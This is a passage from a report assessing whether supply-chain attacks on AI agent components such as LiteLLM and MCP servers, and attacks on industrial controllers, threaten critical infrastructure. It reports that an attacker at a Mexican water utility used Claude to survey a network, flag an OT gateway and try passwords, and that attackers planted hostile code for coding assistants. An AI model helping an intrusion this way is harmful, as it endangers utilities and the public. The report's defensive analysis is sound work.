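The files came to about 340 GB, or 91.7 GB compressed. They related to the websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service: 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The data included names, usernames and email addresses, as well as almost 52,000 files connected with outgoing email. Most of these were automatic notifications with little or no content, but some returned messages may have contained text that members of the public had submitted.

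Some press reports differ from this account. The Commission detected the attack on 24 March, five days after it began, but Network World's *CERT-EU blames Trivy supply chain attack for Europa.eu data breach* (2026) gives 24 March as the date of the attack. The article also puts the theft at 350 GB. CERT-EU gives 71 as the maximum number of clients affected because it was still analysing the databases, but Hartman writes that the breach affected 71.

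CERT-EU says only that ShinyHunters published the stolen data. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) opens by reporting that CERT-EU had confirmed the group as the thieves, but later explains that nobody knew whether ShinyHunters had also received access to the Commission's account. McCarthy lists ShinyHunters among the groups that TeamPCP supplies with access, so a handover of access is plausible.

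The attackers could have used the stolen key to move into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no indication that they did. They did not alter any websites or take them offline, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected.

This breach came through Trivy, a conventional security scanner that agents do not need in order to act, so it is not an example of an attack through an agent component. The attackers also had the Commission's key five days before the malicious versions of LiteLLM existed. The case still shows how much a trusted developer tool can expose at a large public institution, and an agent component running with the same key would presumably have exposed as much.

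### What is known about LiteLLM's victims

Estimates of how many victims the LiteLLM attack had often start from LiteLLM's popularity. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day and mentions projections of several hundred thousand affected systems.

Such projections depend on how long the malicious versions were available, and sources disagree. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. A cyber alert from NHS Digital (2026), which warned English health organisations about the attack, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. heise online reports that the malicious versions remained available until 16:00. Dholakia and Jaff explain that PyPI had finished deleting the packages at 16:00, having already quarantined them.

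The table shows how many times users would normally download LiteLLM in each period, assuming that downloads are spread evenly over the day.

| Time available from 10:39 UTC | Expected downloads |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | About 94,000 |
| Until 13:38 | About 423,000 |
| Until 16:00 | About 758,000 |

Even the lowest of these figures probably overstates the number of affected systems, because one build pipeline may download the same package many times a day and many users specify an older version. LiteLLM says people who used its official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software) or its cloud service were not affected.

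Some organisations may have installed a malicious version without knowing that they used LiteLLM. LiteLLM warns that agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as one of the libraries they need. It advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check which version they received and, if that version was malicious, to replace every credential on the computer.

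Confirmed harm is much harder to count. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that Mandiant had handled many incidents linked to TeamPCP's attacks. Google found attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks, in some cases to deploy ransomware or extort money. It did not say how many of these victims had used LiteLLM.

Mercor, which works with contractors on behalf of AI companies, may be one of them. Hartman describes it as the first confirmed victim of the campaign to come forward, but does not say which product the attackers got in through. The breach exposed contractors' passports and video interviews, and the extortion group LAPSUS$ published samples of Mercor's internal data. Another victim, the sports data company Sportradar, was breached through Trivy. Its stolen data included 328 pairs of access keys, some of which might have opened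 other companies' systems.

Larger totals cover the whole campaign, so they cannot be used to count the organisations attacked through LiteLLM. By early April, Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected "SaaS environments", meaning organisations' accounts with online software services. Hartman also cites an estimate that attackers took data from about 500,000 machines.

### Why water utilities received a warning

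In its July alert, the FBI names Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM and the Telnyx kit, and warns that criminals working with TeamPCP will probably use stolen credentials long after the original theft. Attackers could therefore still break into a company that kept its old cloud keys after March.

A week after the alert, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, noted in *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026) that many utilities rely on suppliers, cloud tools and security products that connect to sensitive systems. A utility that writes no software could still be at risk if one of its suppliers ran a compromised tool.

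Suppose a contractor maintains a water company's customer portal and stores the portal's cloud key in its own build pipeline. If that pipeline ran the malicious version of LiteLLM, the attackers could steal the key and use it to enter the water company's cloud account without breaking into the company's own computers. They would still need a separate route to the equipment that treats the water.

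Neither the FBI nor WaterISAC reports that this happened to a utility. The NHS alert shows that health officials considered LiteLLM a possible risk to their organisations, but it does not name any that were attacked. There is slightly more evidence for finance. Hartman reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found affected organisations in financial services and insurance, though without naming them or describing any loss of service.

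Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August and charged them over their alleged roles in TeamPCP. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that the group's code had "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations. SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers* reports that losses are believed to total hundreds of millions of dollars. Police also said at a press conference that the attacks had interrupted victims' operations, according to a transcript in *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (ramimac, 2026). This is weak evidence of harm to infrastructure, because an interruption could be anything from a halted software release to the failure of an essential service.

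### TeamPCP's later attacks on AI coding tools

TeamPCP attacked agent components more directly after March. Google's report of 8 September, which covers April to June, describes large-scale attacks on the software registries PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group published malicious copies of MCP servers and put hostile code in GitHub repositories that AI coding assistants copy. The group's malware also placed files in the folders where coding agents keep their settings.

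The group had a commercial reason to target these tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), it collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. Google also expects imitators, partly because TeamPCP's malware is now publicly available. This kind of attack may therefore continue even if the arrests stop the group.

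SiliconANGLE's headline refers to a different case in the same report, in which an attacker who had already broken into a company's cloud systems built their own group of AI agents to collect credentials from other targets. Google does not attribute this case to TeamPCP.

### How far the attackers got on the five stages

The table compares what is known about attacks through LiteLLM with the breach of the European Commission. That breach serves only as a comparison, because the attackers did not use an agent component.

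| Stage | Through LiteLLM | European Commission, through Trivy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The target installs the compromised software | Yes, but the number of organisations is unknown | Yes |
| 2. The software serves the attacker | Yes, by stealing credentials | Yes, by stealing a cloud key |
| 3. The attacker gains wider access | Google reports attempts, without naming victims | Yes, though with no sign of a move into other accounts |
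| 4. The attacker reaches control systems | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| 5. An essential service fails | No public evidence | No interruption to the websites |

The blanks at stages four and five are more informative for the Commission than for LiteLLM. CERT-EU investigated one known victim and published its findings, whereas most of LiteLLM's victims are anonymous and some may not know they were attacked. If a criminal bought a stolen key and used it months later, investigators could easily record the break-in as ordinary credential theft and never trace it to LiteLLM.

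## Where do infrastructure operators depend on AI agents and their components?

Infrastructure operators mainly use AI agents to do office work, write software and advise control-room staff. The evidence is best for energy, where 27% of companies in a survey published in March 2026 had integrated agents across their organisation. There is much less evidence of operators letting agents change a physical process, and the best-documented case does not involve a language model.

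Operators also depend on agents they do not run, because contractors, equipment suppliers and cloud companies use them too. A water company could ban agents from its own computers and still have its data pass through another company's agent.

### What the surveys measure

The most useful figures come from an S&P Global (2026) survey of staff at utilities and oil and gas companies. In that survey, 27% of respondents said their organisation used agents throughout, and another 33% said it used them in particular departments or projects. Across all industries, the figures were 18% and 27% respectively. S&P Global does not state the sample size, and oil producers may differ from electricity or water utilities in their use of agents.

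About a quarter of the AI projects that these companies had funded in the past year were meant to become fully autonomous, and another 25% were meant to act alone under set conditions. These figures reflect what the companies planned, and they don't distinguish a "fully autonomous" project that sorts invoices from one that operates a valve.

Other surveys cover AI in general. RCR Wireless (2026) reports on a Cisco survey of OT decision-makers. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) covers AI for protecting OT, while Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* covers defensive uses across national infrastructure. Deloitte asked companies how many of their AI experiments had gone into everyday use.

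| Survey | Respondents | Finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, March 2026 | Utilities and oil and gas companies | 27% have integrated agents across the organisation | Agents |
| Cisco, April 2026 | Over 1,000 OT decision-makers, 19 countries, 21 sectors | 61% run AI in live operations; 20% call their use mature | Any AI |
| Nozomi Networks, July 2026 | Industrial companies | 87.7% use, test or plan it; 7.9% have deployed it for several functions | AI for OT security |
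| Bridewell, 2026 | National infrastructure organisations | 36% use AI to automate their response to incidents | AI for cyber defence |
| Deloitte, finance | 573 respondents | 24% have put at least 40% of their AI experiments into use | Any AI |
| Deloitte, life sciences and health | 378 respondents | 28% have done so | Any AI |

Only the first row counts agents. A camera system that spots faulty parts could count towards Cisco's 61%, and drug companies could count towards Deloitte's health figure. Cisco, Nozomi Networks and Bridewell sell products or services to the kinds of organisation they surveyed. None of these figures shows how many water utilities, hospitals, banks, transport operators or government bodies use agents.

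Regulators have had the same difficulty. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year, and calls the rule one of the first of its kind in the country.

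The first lists were due in mid-November, but they may not show how many utilities use agents. The order, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including forecasting software that utilities have used for years.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without records of this, a utility would struggle to tell whether a compromised component had misled its agent.

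### Office assistants and coding tools

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that the state's utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model power cuts and serve customers. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it for customer service, inspections and mapping. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images when deciding where to cut back vegetation. Some of these systems may be agents, but the public descriptions are not enough to confirm this.

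For government, *The Invisible Backbone*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. Given the survey's date, most of those answers probably refer to chatbots rather than agents. For transport, ARI's example is the Department of Transportation's use of machine learning to predict flight delays, which doesn't require an agent.

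Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade and increasingly use it to write code and defend their networks, according to a Treasury report that ARI cites. In health, HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an opinion piece by a former CIA official, describes Amazon's Health AI, an agent that interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and helps with prescriptions. Amazon has extended it to more than 200 million Prime members, a figure that measures access rather than use. Because the service is for consumers, it provides little evidence about agents inside hospitals.

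Agent components probably enter operators' systems most often through coding tools, since software development is the main use of agents. These tools are also among the more dangerous to lose control of, because they often have access to source code and cloud keys.

### Advisory tools in control rooms

The clearest named deployment is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's electricity grid and oversees reliability for much of the western United States. CAISO uses agents to review outages. Its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* explains that an outage here usually means a company takes a power station or transmission line out of service for maintenance. CAISO has to check that the grid can cope without that equipment.

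California ISO's pilot of OATI's generative AI platform dates to July 2025 and was a first for a US grid operator, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Khuhro, a senior vice-president of OATI, which supplies the system, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it is now in daily use.

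CAISO receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Several agents divide up the work:

- One reviews the next day's outages every night and flags anything unusual. It gets through more than 500 requests in under eight minutes.
- Another answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, and cites its sources.
- A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff if conditions change.

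The analysts see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision, so on Khuhro's account a compromised component could not approve an outage. It would, however, have access to the outage plans and some influence over the advice. That influence could matter if analysts came to rely on the nightly report and stopped checking the requests it did not flag.

Latitude Media quotes one of the people behind the system as expecting "hundreds of agents" eventually. More agents would probably mean more components and permissions to review.

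Other advisory tools are at earlier stages. NLR, a US national laboratory, has developed a tool that helps operators interpret alarms and runs its AI model on the premises. Amazon Web Services (2026) has proposed an agentic "co-operator" for grid control rooms that would draw on SCADA readings, weather, market data and outage schedules. Its slides cite a Gartner forecast that 40% of power and utility control rooms will adopt AI by 2027. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time.

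Some of these systems will probably use MCP. Khuhro describes a design by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which agents use the protocol to run conventional software that calculates how power flows through the grid. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, wants operators to keep manual control and is exploring tools that hold operational data separately from the model. An operator that runs the model locally doesn't depend on an outside AI service, but the agent would still need tools and libraries that others may have written.

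### Agents that control a physical process

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly control the equipment that removes acid gases from natural gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese company that supplied them. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) reports that the company first trained and tested the agents in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to its own control system and extended their role in three phases.

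These agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions through trial and error. They are not language models that choose tools in response to written requests, so a hostile skill or tool description could not steer them. An attacker who compromised Yokogawa's software might be able to interfere with the process, but that would be a conventional supply-chain attack on a control system.

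There may be other cases. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports serious discussions and "some early deployments" of agentic AI to make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Robert Lee, who wrote the article, heads the OT security company Dragos and has wide contact with operators, but he names none in the article. It is also unclear whether those systems use language models. Agencies from several countries issued advice on AI in OT in December 2025, so governments evidently expect more such deployments.

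### What agents' tools can do

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of the labels in a sample.

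Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to assess in advance because an agent could use the same browser tool to read a weather forecast or to log in to a supplier's maintenance website.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for industry, logistics, health care, public safety, sustainability and regulation together made up about 5% of the tools and less than 1% of tool downloads. The health tools usually supported less risky tasks, such as processing medical images, and did not authorise prescriptions.

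Finance was the main exception. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, developed this part of the study in a trial with UK financial authorities. The increase shows that payment tools are available to agents, but not that banks have connected those tools to their main payment systems.

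The 65% figure measures what agents could do rather than what they did, because Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installed a browser server only to read web pages would still add to the count of action tools. Stein could also match only 3,854 of the servers to download records.

The study also covers only public tools. An electricity company that connected an agent to its control system would probably build the connection privately or buy it from a supplier, so the small number of public industrial tools is only weak evidence that operators aren't making such connections.

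### Three kinds of dependence

An operator's exposure depends partly on who runs the agent. The table gives the access that a compromised component would inherit in each case.

| Dependence | Example | Access a compromised component would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own agents | An engineer's office assistant or coding agent | The permissions of the employee or account that runs the agent |
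| Agents of contractors and equipment suppliers | A contractor's agent that maintains a customer portal | The operator's data and credentials that the contractor holds, plus any remote access the agent can use |
| Cloud and AI services shared by many operators | A model reached over the internet, or a common integration library | The requests, replies and keys that pass through it, possibly for many operators at once |

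An operator has the most control over its own agents. It can restrict their permissions, choose their components and turn them off. But even these agents often depend on other people's code. In the S&P Global survey, 49% of energy companies had developed AI internally, and internal developers commonly use public libraries and outside models.

Suppliers are at least as important. In the same survey, which allowed more than one answer, 46% of companies had commissioned custom AI from another company, 46% had received AI as an upgrade or add-on to an existing application, and 45% had bought hardware with AI built in. An operator can therefore acquire an agent through an upgrade without deciding to adopt one.

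CAISO's outage agents belong in this group too, because they run in OATI's data centres. OATI says its network meets the security standards for the North American grid, but CAISO still has to trust OATI to choose and check the agents' components, much as Drift's customers trusted Salesloft to protect their tokens.

Energy companies disagree about who is responsible when an autonomous system does something unintended. Among them, 36% mainly hold their own technical team responsible, 26% the AI vendor, and 24% divide responsibility between technical and business teams.

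With a shared service, or a shared library such as LiteLLM, one compromise can affect many operators that have no connection with each other.

### How much can organisations see of their AI supply chains?

Plexal, a UK innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre tried to find out where infrastructure operators depend on AI agents and their components. They published their study, *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, in March 2026 with support from the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between the UK government, universities and industry. The researchers reviewed published work, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, and held a workshop in September 2025 with 17 people from 10 organisations.

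Of the 18 people surveyed, 14 (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 5 (28%) reported changing vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. Some respondents shared an employer, so the share of organisations that had changed vendors may not be 28%.

The researchers also identified 11 "grey zones", where it is unclear who controls a component or answers for it. Several concern agents directly:

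- **Agent ecosystems:** Plugins from outside developers may bring in components that nobody has verified.
- **Models as a service:** Customers have little oversight of the model or the systems behind it.
- **Open-source software:** Hidden dependencies can pass malicious code down the supply chain.
- **Unofficial use:** Employees adopt AI tools that security teams do not know about.

One of the study's worked examples is a compromised connection to an outside service, which could let an attacker read data or change how an AI system behaves if the connection has excessive permissions.

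The study is better for identifying possible weaknesses than for estimating how common they are. Its published list of participants includes Lloyds Banking Group, BAE Systems, Microsoft, Cisco, UK government staff and the Oxford centre itself, but no energy company, water company or hospital. The results therefore can't show how well a typical water company understands its AI suppliers, though smaller utilities would probably find this harder than Microsoft or a large bank would.

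### Are shared AI services becoming infrastructure themselves?

ARI argues that the US president should designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It bases this argument on a government framework with four tests: the sector must be coherent, its disruption must be seriously damaging, existing rules must leave a gap, and closer coordination must help. ARI is mainly concerned that only a handful of companies build the most widely used models, so a weakness in one model could spread to every product that relies on it.

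Stein raises a similar possibility, that a faulty update to one popular model could make many agents fail together. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for a UK defence institute, extends the argument to shared libraries and tools. It cites as a precedent Shai-Hulud, a 2025 attack on a public software registry that compromised up to 25,000 projects through a few popular packages. The commentary adds that customers often lack the contractual power or technical knowledge to check what an AI product is built on.

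However, a widely used service is not necessarily essential. Electricity is infrastructure partly because a hospital cannot easily do without it, whereas most operators could probably switch off an office assistant and still supply water or power. If CAISO lost its outage agents, five analysts working eight hours each could in principle do a day's reviews.

Operators also abandon AI projects quite often. Energy companies in the S&P Global survey had terminated 34% of the projects they started in the past year, including 9% that they had already deployed. Another 37% were running successfully, so the companies had terminated roughly one in five of the projects that reached deployment. The vendor changes in the Plexal and Oxford study also suggest that some organisations can find substitutes.

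This reply is convincing for most current uses, but it depends on staff still being able to do the work by hand. Lee urges operators to document which AI systems they depend on and to maintain the ability to run without them, which suggests that he does not think all operators can be sure of keeping that ability. Replacing a supplier may also take months if its AI is built into hardware, and the substitute could use the same model or library as the product it replaces.

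The reply also deals better with a service that stops working than with one an attacker has compromised. If an AI service goes offline, staff will notice and can turn to another tool or do the task themselves. But they may not notice a component that copies credentials while working normally. By the time they switch it off, the attacker could already have access to other systems.

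## How have recent attackers reached industrial control systems?

In 2026, attackers tampered with controllers that run water, energy and local government services in the United States. Where investigators have published the route, operators had connected the controllers to the internet, so the attackers could reach them without going through an office network or an AI agent. In two other cases, a break-in at a Mexican water utility and preparations for attacks on Siemens controllers, the attackers used AI as their own tool.

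### The Iranian-affiliated campaign

The clearest official evidence of harm comes from the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by seven US government bodies. Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted programmable logic controllers in the water and energy sectors and in government services, including municipal ones. In a few cases this interrupted operations and cost the victims money. The agencies do not name the victims or say how many there were.

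The attackers connected to poorly protected programmable logic controllers from rented servers, using the programming software that manufacturers supply to engineers. They copied the file that holds a controller's program, then changed or deleted parts of it. They also altered the readings on control-room screens.

The agencies first published the advisory on 7 April, when they knew mainly of attacks on Rockwell Automation's controllers. In their 22 July update, they added Schneider Electric and Siemens products and described a more worrying attack on one US victim. The attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also warned that the attackers' changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become dangerous without staff knowing. The update reports no injuries or damaged equipment.

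These attackers skipped the first three stages of the five-stage scale and reached stage four, and probably stage five in at least a few cases.

The agencies think the attacks escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. They compare the campaign to one that began in November 2023, when CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices. They do not name CyberAv3ngers as the group responsible for the later campaign, but Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) links the group to it.

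IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's findings. In 2023 the group mostly left political messages on screens. It then spent 18 months building a changing set of more than 65 rented servers, equipped with commercial engineering software, and targeted organisations in the UK as well as the United States. It needed no custom malware, and its connections could look like an engineer's normal work. The FBI's list of the attackers' internet addresses also suggests long preparation, because it links some addresses to the group from January 2025, 14 months before the first disruption in the advisory.

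A group that patient could presumably have tried to compromise a software supplier or an agent component. It chose exposed controllers instead, which suggests that they were easier to attack. The FBI's advisory does not mention any use of AI.

### The July outage in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News (2026). The best-known case is Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator there found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed.

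Braham's residents did not lose their water supply. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, and the city's water tower usually holds enough for two days. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that the attack shut down the plant's operating controls for nearly two hours. It dates the outage to 13 July, which is probably a mistake, because other accounts place Braham among the attacks two weeks later.

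Braham is a borderline case of stage five. The plant stopped and the city had to ask people to save water, but nobody lost their water supply.

The effects elsewhere in the state were milder. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, so its staff ran them manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected their automated controls, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency. The state's IT agency told The Hacker News that it was still working out how many of the 30 affected systems had suffered operational disruption.

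#### What caused it?

Minnesota's IT agency found that the incidents had similar timing and methods of access, but officials did not publicly identify the product or weakness involved. A federal alert from the same week gives a likely explanation. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports attacks on water companies in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers reached two older types of Rockwell controller over the internet and locked the operators out, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

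Some companies reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), also reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

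The FBI and EPA (the US environmental regulator) do not mention Minnesota. The match with Braham is based on the timing and on the Braham plant's connection to the internet. Braham's mayor said the city had since disconnected the plant, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*.

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the agency as saying the attackers commonly went through PLCs "connected directly to a cellular modem". SC Media's headline, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, refers to utilities rather than systems, which could overstate the number of victims because one utility may run several systems.

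#### Have officials linked it to Iran?

As of late August, no official statement had publicly linked the Minnesota attacks to the Iranian-affiliated campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cites several US officials who said that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit, but the University of Minnesota centre notes that the federal government had not confirmed this. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain on 27 August.

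Other publications link the attacks to Iran more confidently. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats them as Iranian on the basis of press reports and analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) says only that Iran-linked groups are suspected.

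The technical evidence is mixed on whether the same group carried out both campaigns. Both targeted Rockwell controllers connected to the internet, but the FBI lists different models for each. The late-July attackers mainly locked staff out, whereas the earlier attackers rewrote controllers' programs. However, one organisation found altered programs at several sites after the July attacks, which makes the two campaigns look more alike. Iran is a plausible suspect, but similar methods and convenient timing do not prove that one group was responsible for both.

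There is even less reason to connect Minnesota with the Siemens activity that US agencies described in August, because by the end of July the FBI had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell controllers.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory by five US agencies, warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts that target a widely used family of controllers. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory and program.

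The attackers find their targets with services that scan the internet for connected devices. They look for controllers with outdated software, weak passwords or no password at all. The family includes safety controllers, whose job is to prevent dangerous conditions. The most targeted sectors are:

- critical manufacturing
- energy
- water and wastewater
- chemicals
- food and agriculture
- commercial facilities

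In its press release of 19 August, NSA (2026) calls the activity described in the advisory "targeted reconnaissance and capability development". The advisory lists disrupted services, injuries and broken equipment as possible consequences, but does not report that any occurred. It does not name the attackers or any victims. The Iranian-affiliated group has also targeted Siemens controllers, but this is weak evidence that it is responsible, since different attackers can target the same manufacturer's equipment.

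The attackers may have gone beyond reconnaissance. The agencies also report that the attackers wrote data to controllers, possibly to test their tools or to prepare for a later attack. If those controllers belonged to operators, the attackers had already reached stage four.

News coverage can make the activity seem more destructive than the agencies do. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, has an alarming title but reports that the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing.

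The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the skill and time attackers need to write such scripts. This is plausible, but the advisory gives no measurements and does not explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The attackers also relied on a free software library that handles communication with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could probably have written similar scripts without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

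### The Monterrey water utility

The Monterrey intrusion provides much better evidence of what AI did for an attacker. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from attacks on Mexican government organisations. They asked Dragos to help analyse the part about a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11 government victims besides the utility.

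The wider campaign ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The attackers broke into the utility in January, as SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* also reports.

Dragos examined more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools for it. OpenAI's GPT models processed the information that the attacker collected and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what happened at the utility:

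1. The attacker compromised the utility's office network.
2. The attacker told Claude to gather information about that network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a program that passes data between control systems and office systems.
3. Nobody had told Claude anything about OT. It nevertheless identified the gateway as a possible way into the control systems and rated it an important target.
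4. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked.
5. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

The intrusion therefore reached the equivalent of stage three but not stage four. The route ended at a login page, so Dragos's claim that AI helped the attacker develop a "viable access pathway" to OT seems too strong.

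Using Claude mainly made the attacker faster. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker entering the office network, which Dragos says usually takes considerably longer by hand. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring networks and stealing credentials. Another tool, for controlling compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. The techniques were well known, and Dragos found no new methods for attacking industrial equipment.

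The attacker showed no real knowledge of OT and had not set out to find it. This matters for attacks on agent components because most of the criminals behind them seem to want money or credentials. A thief who broke into a utility's office network with a stolen token might once have left without noticing the control systems, but could now discover them by accident when using an AI model to survey the network.

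But the utility's own use of AI had no known part in the intrusion.

### How the entry routes compare

| Activity | Route to the control systems | Attackers' use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | From the office network to an industrial gateway | Planning, tools and analysis | Login attempts failed; no evidence of entry to OT |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign, since March 2026 | PLCs on the internet | None mentioned | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases; safety instructions overridden at one victim |
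| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 | Not published, but the plant was connected to the internet | None mentioned | Plant offline for 90 minutes to two hours |
| Water companies in at least seven states, from 27 July 2026 | PLCs on the internet, often through cellular modems | None mentioned | Loss of pressure, flooding and boil-water notices |
| Siemens controllers, advisory of August 2026 | PLCs on the internet, or poorly separated from other networks | Writing scripts | Data read and changed; no damage reported |

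The attacks that caused disruption were the simplest ones. Monterrey is the only case in which the attacker is known to have tried to get from an office network into OT. An attacker who compromised an agent component would usually have to take the same route, since most components run on office or cloud systems. The Monterrey attempt failed, which shows that an attacker with broad office access may still be unable to reach the controls, but one case is too little evidence to judge how often other attempts would succeed.

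Suppliers contributed to several of these weaknesses. CISA warns that equipment vendors and contractors sometimes install cellular modems that the operator has no record of, so even a well-run water company may not know that a controller is on the internet. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had provided similar network set-ups to several victims. If one contractor uses the same insecure set-up for every customer, an attacker who learns to exploit it can repeat the attack elsewhere.

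A breach at Micro-Comm, which supplies control technology to water companies, comes closer to a supply-chain attack. In late August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 of Micro-Comm's files, according to SC Media. A ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility and said it wanted money.

Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the stolen material included product diagrams and customers' configurations. He fears that attackers could use an AI model to turn such documents into tools tailored to Micro-Comm's equipment. His worry is reasonable, since Claude used a manufacturer's public documentation in Monterrey, but SC Media does not report that anyone used the stolen files to enter a utility.

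### Why has no case involved an agent component?

None of the published accounts of these attacks, the latest from 30 November 2026, describes an attacker getting in through a compromised skill, plugin, MCP server, connector or integration library. Monterrey is the least certain case because *AI in the Breach* does not explain how the attacker first entered the office network, though nothing in it points to an agent component. The published accounts of attacks on components such as LiteLLM and Drift's connector tokens do not describe any attacker going on to reach a control system.

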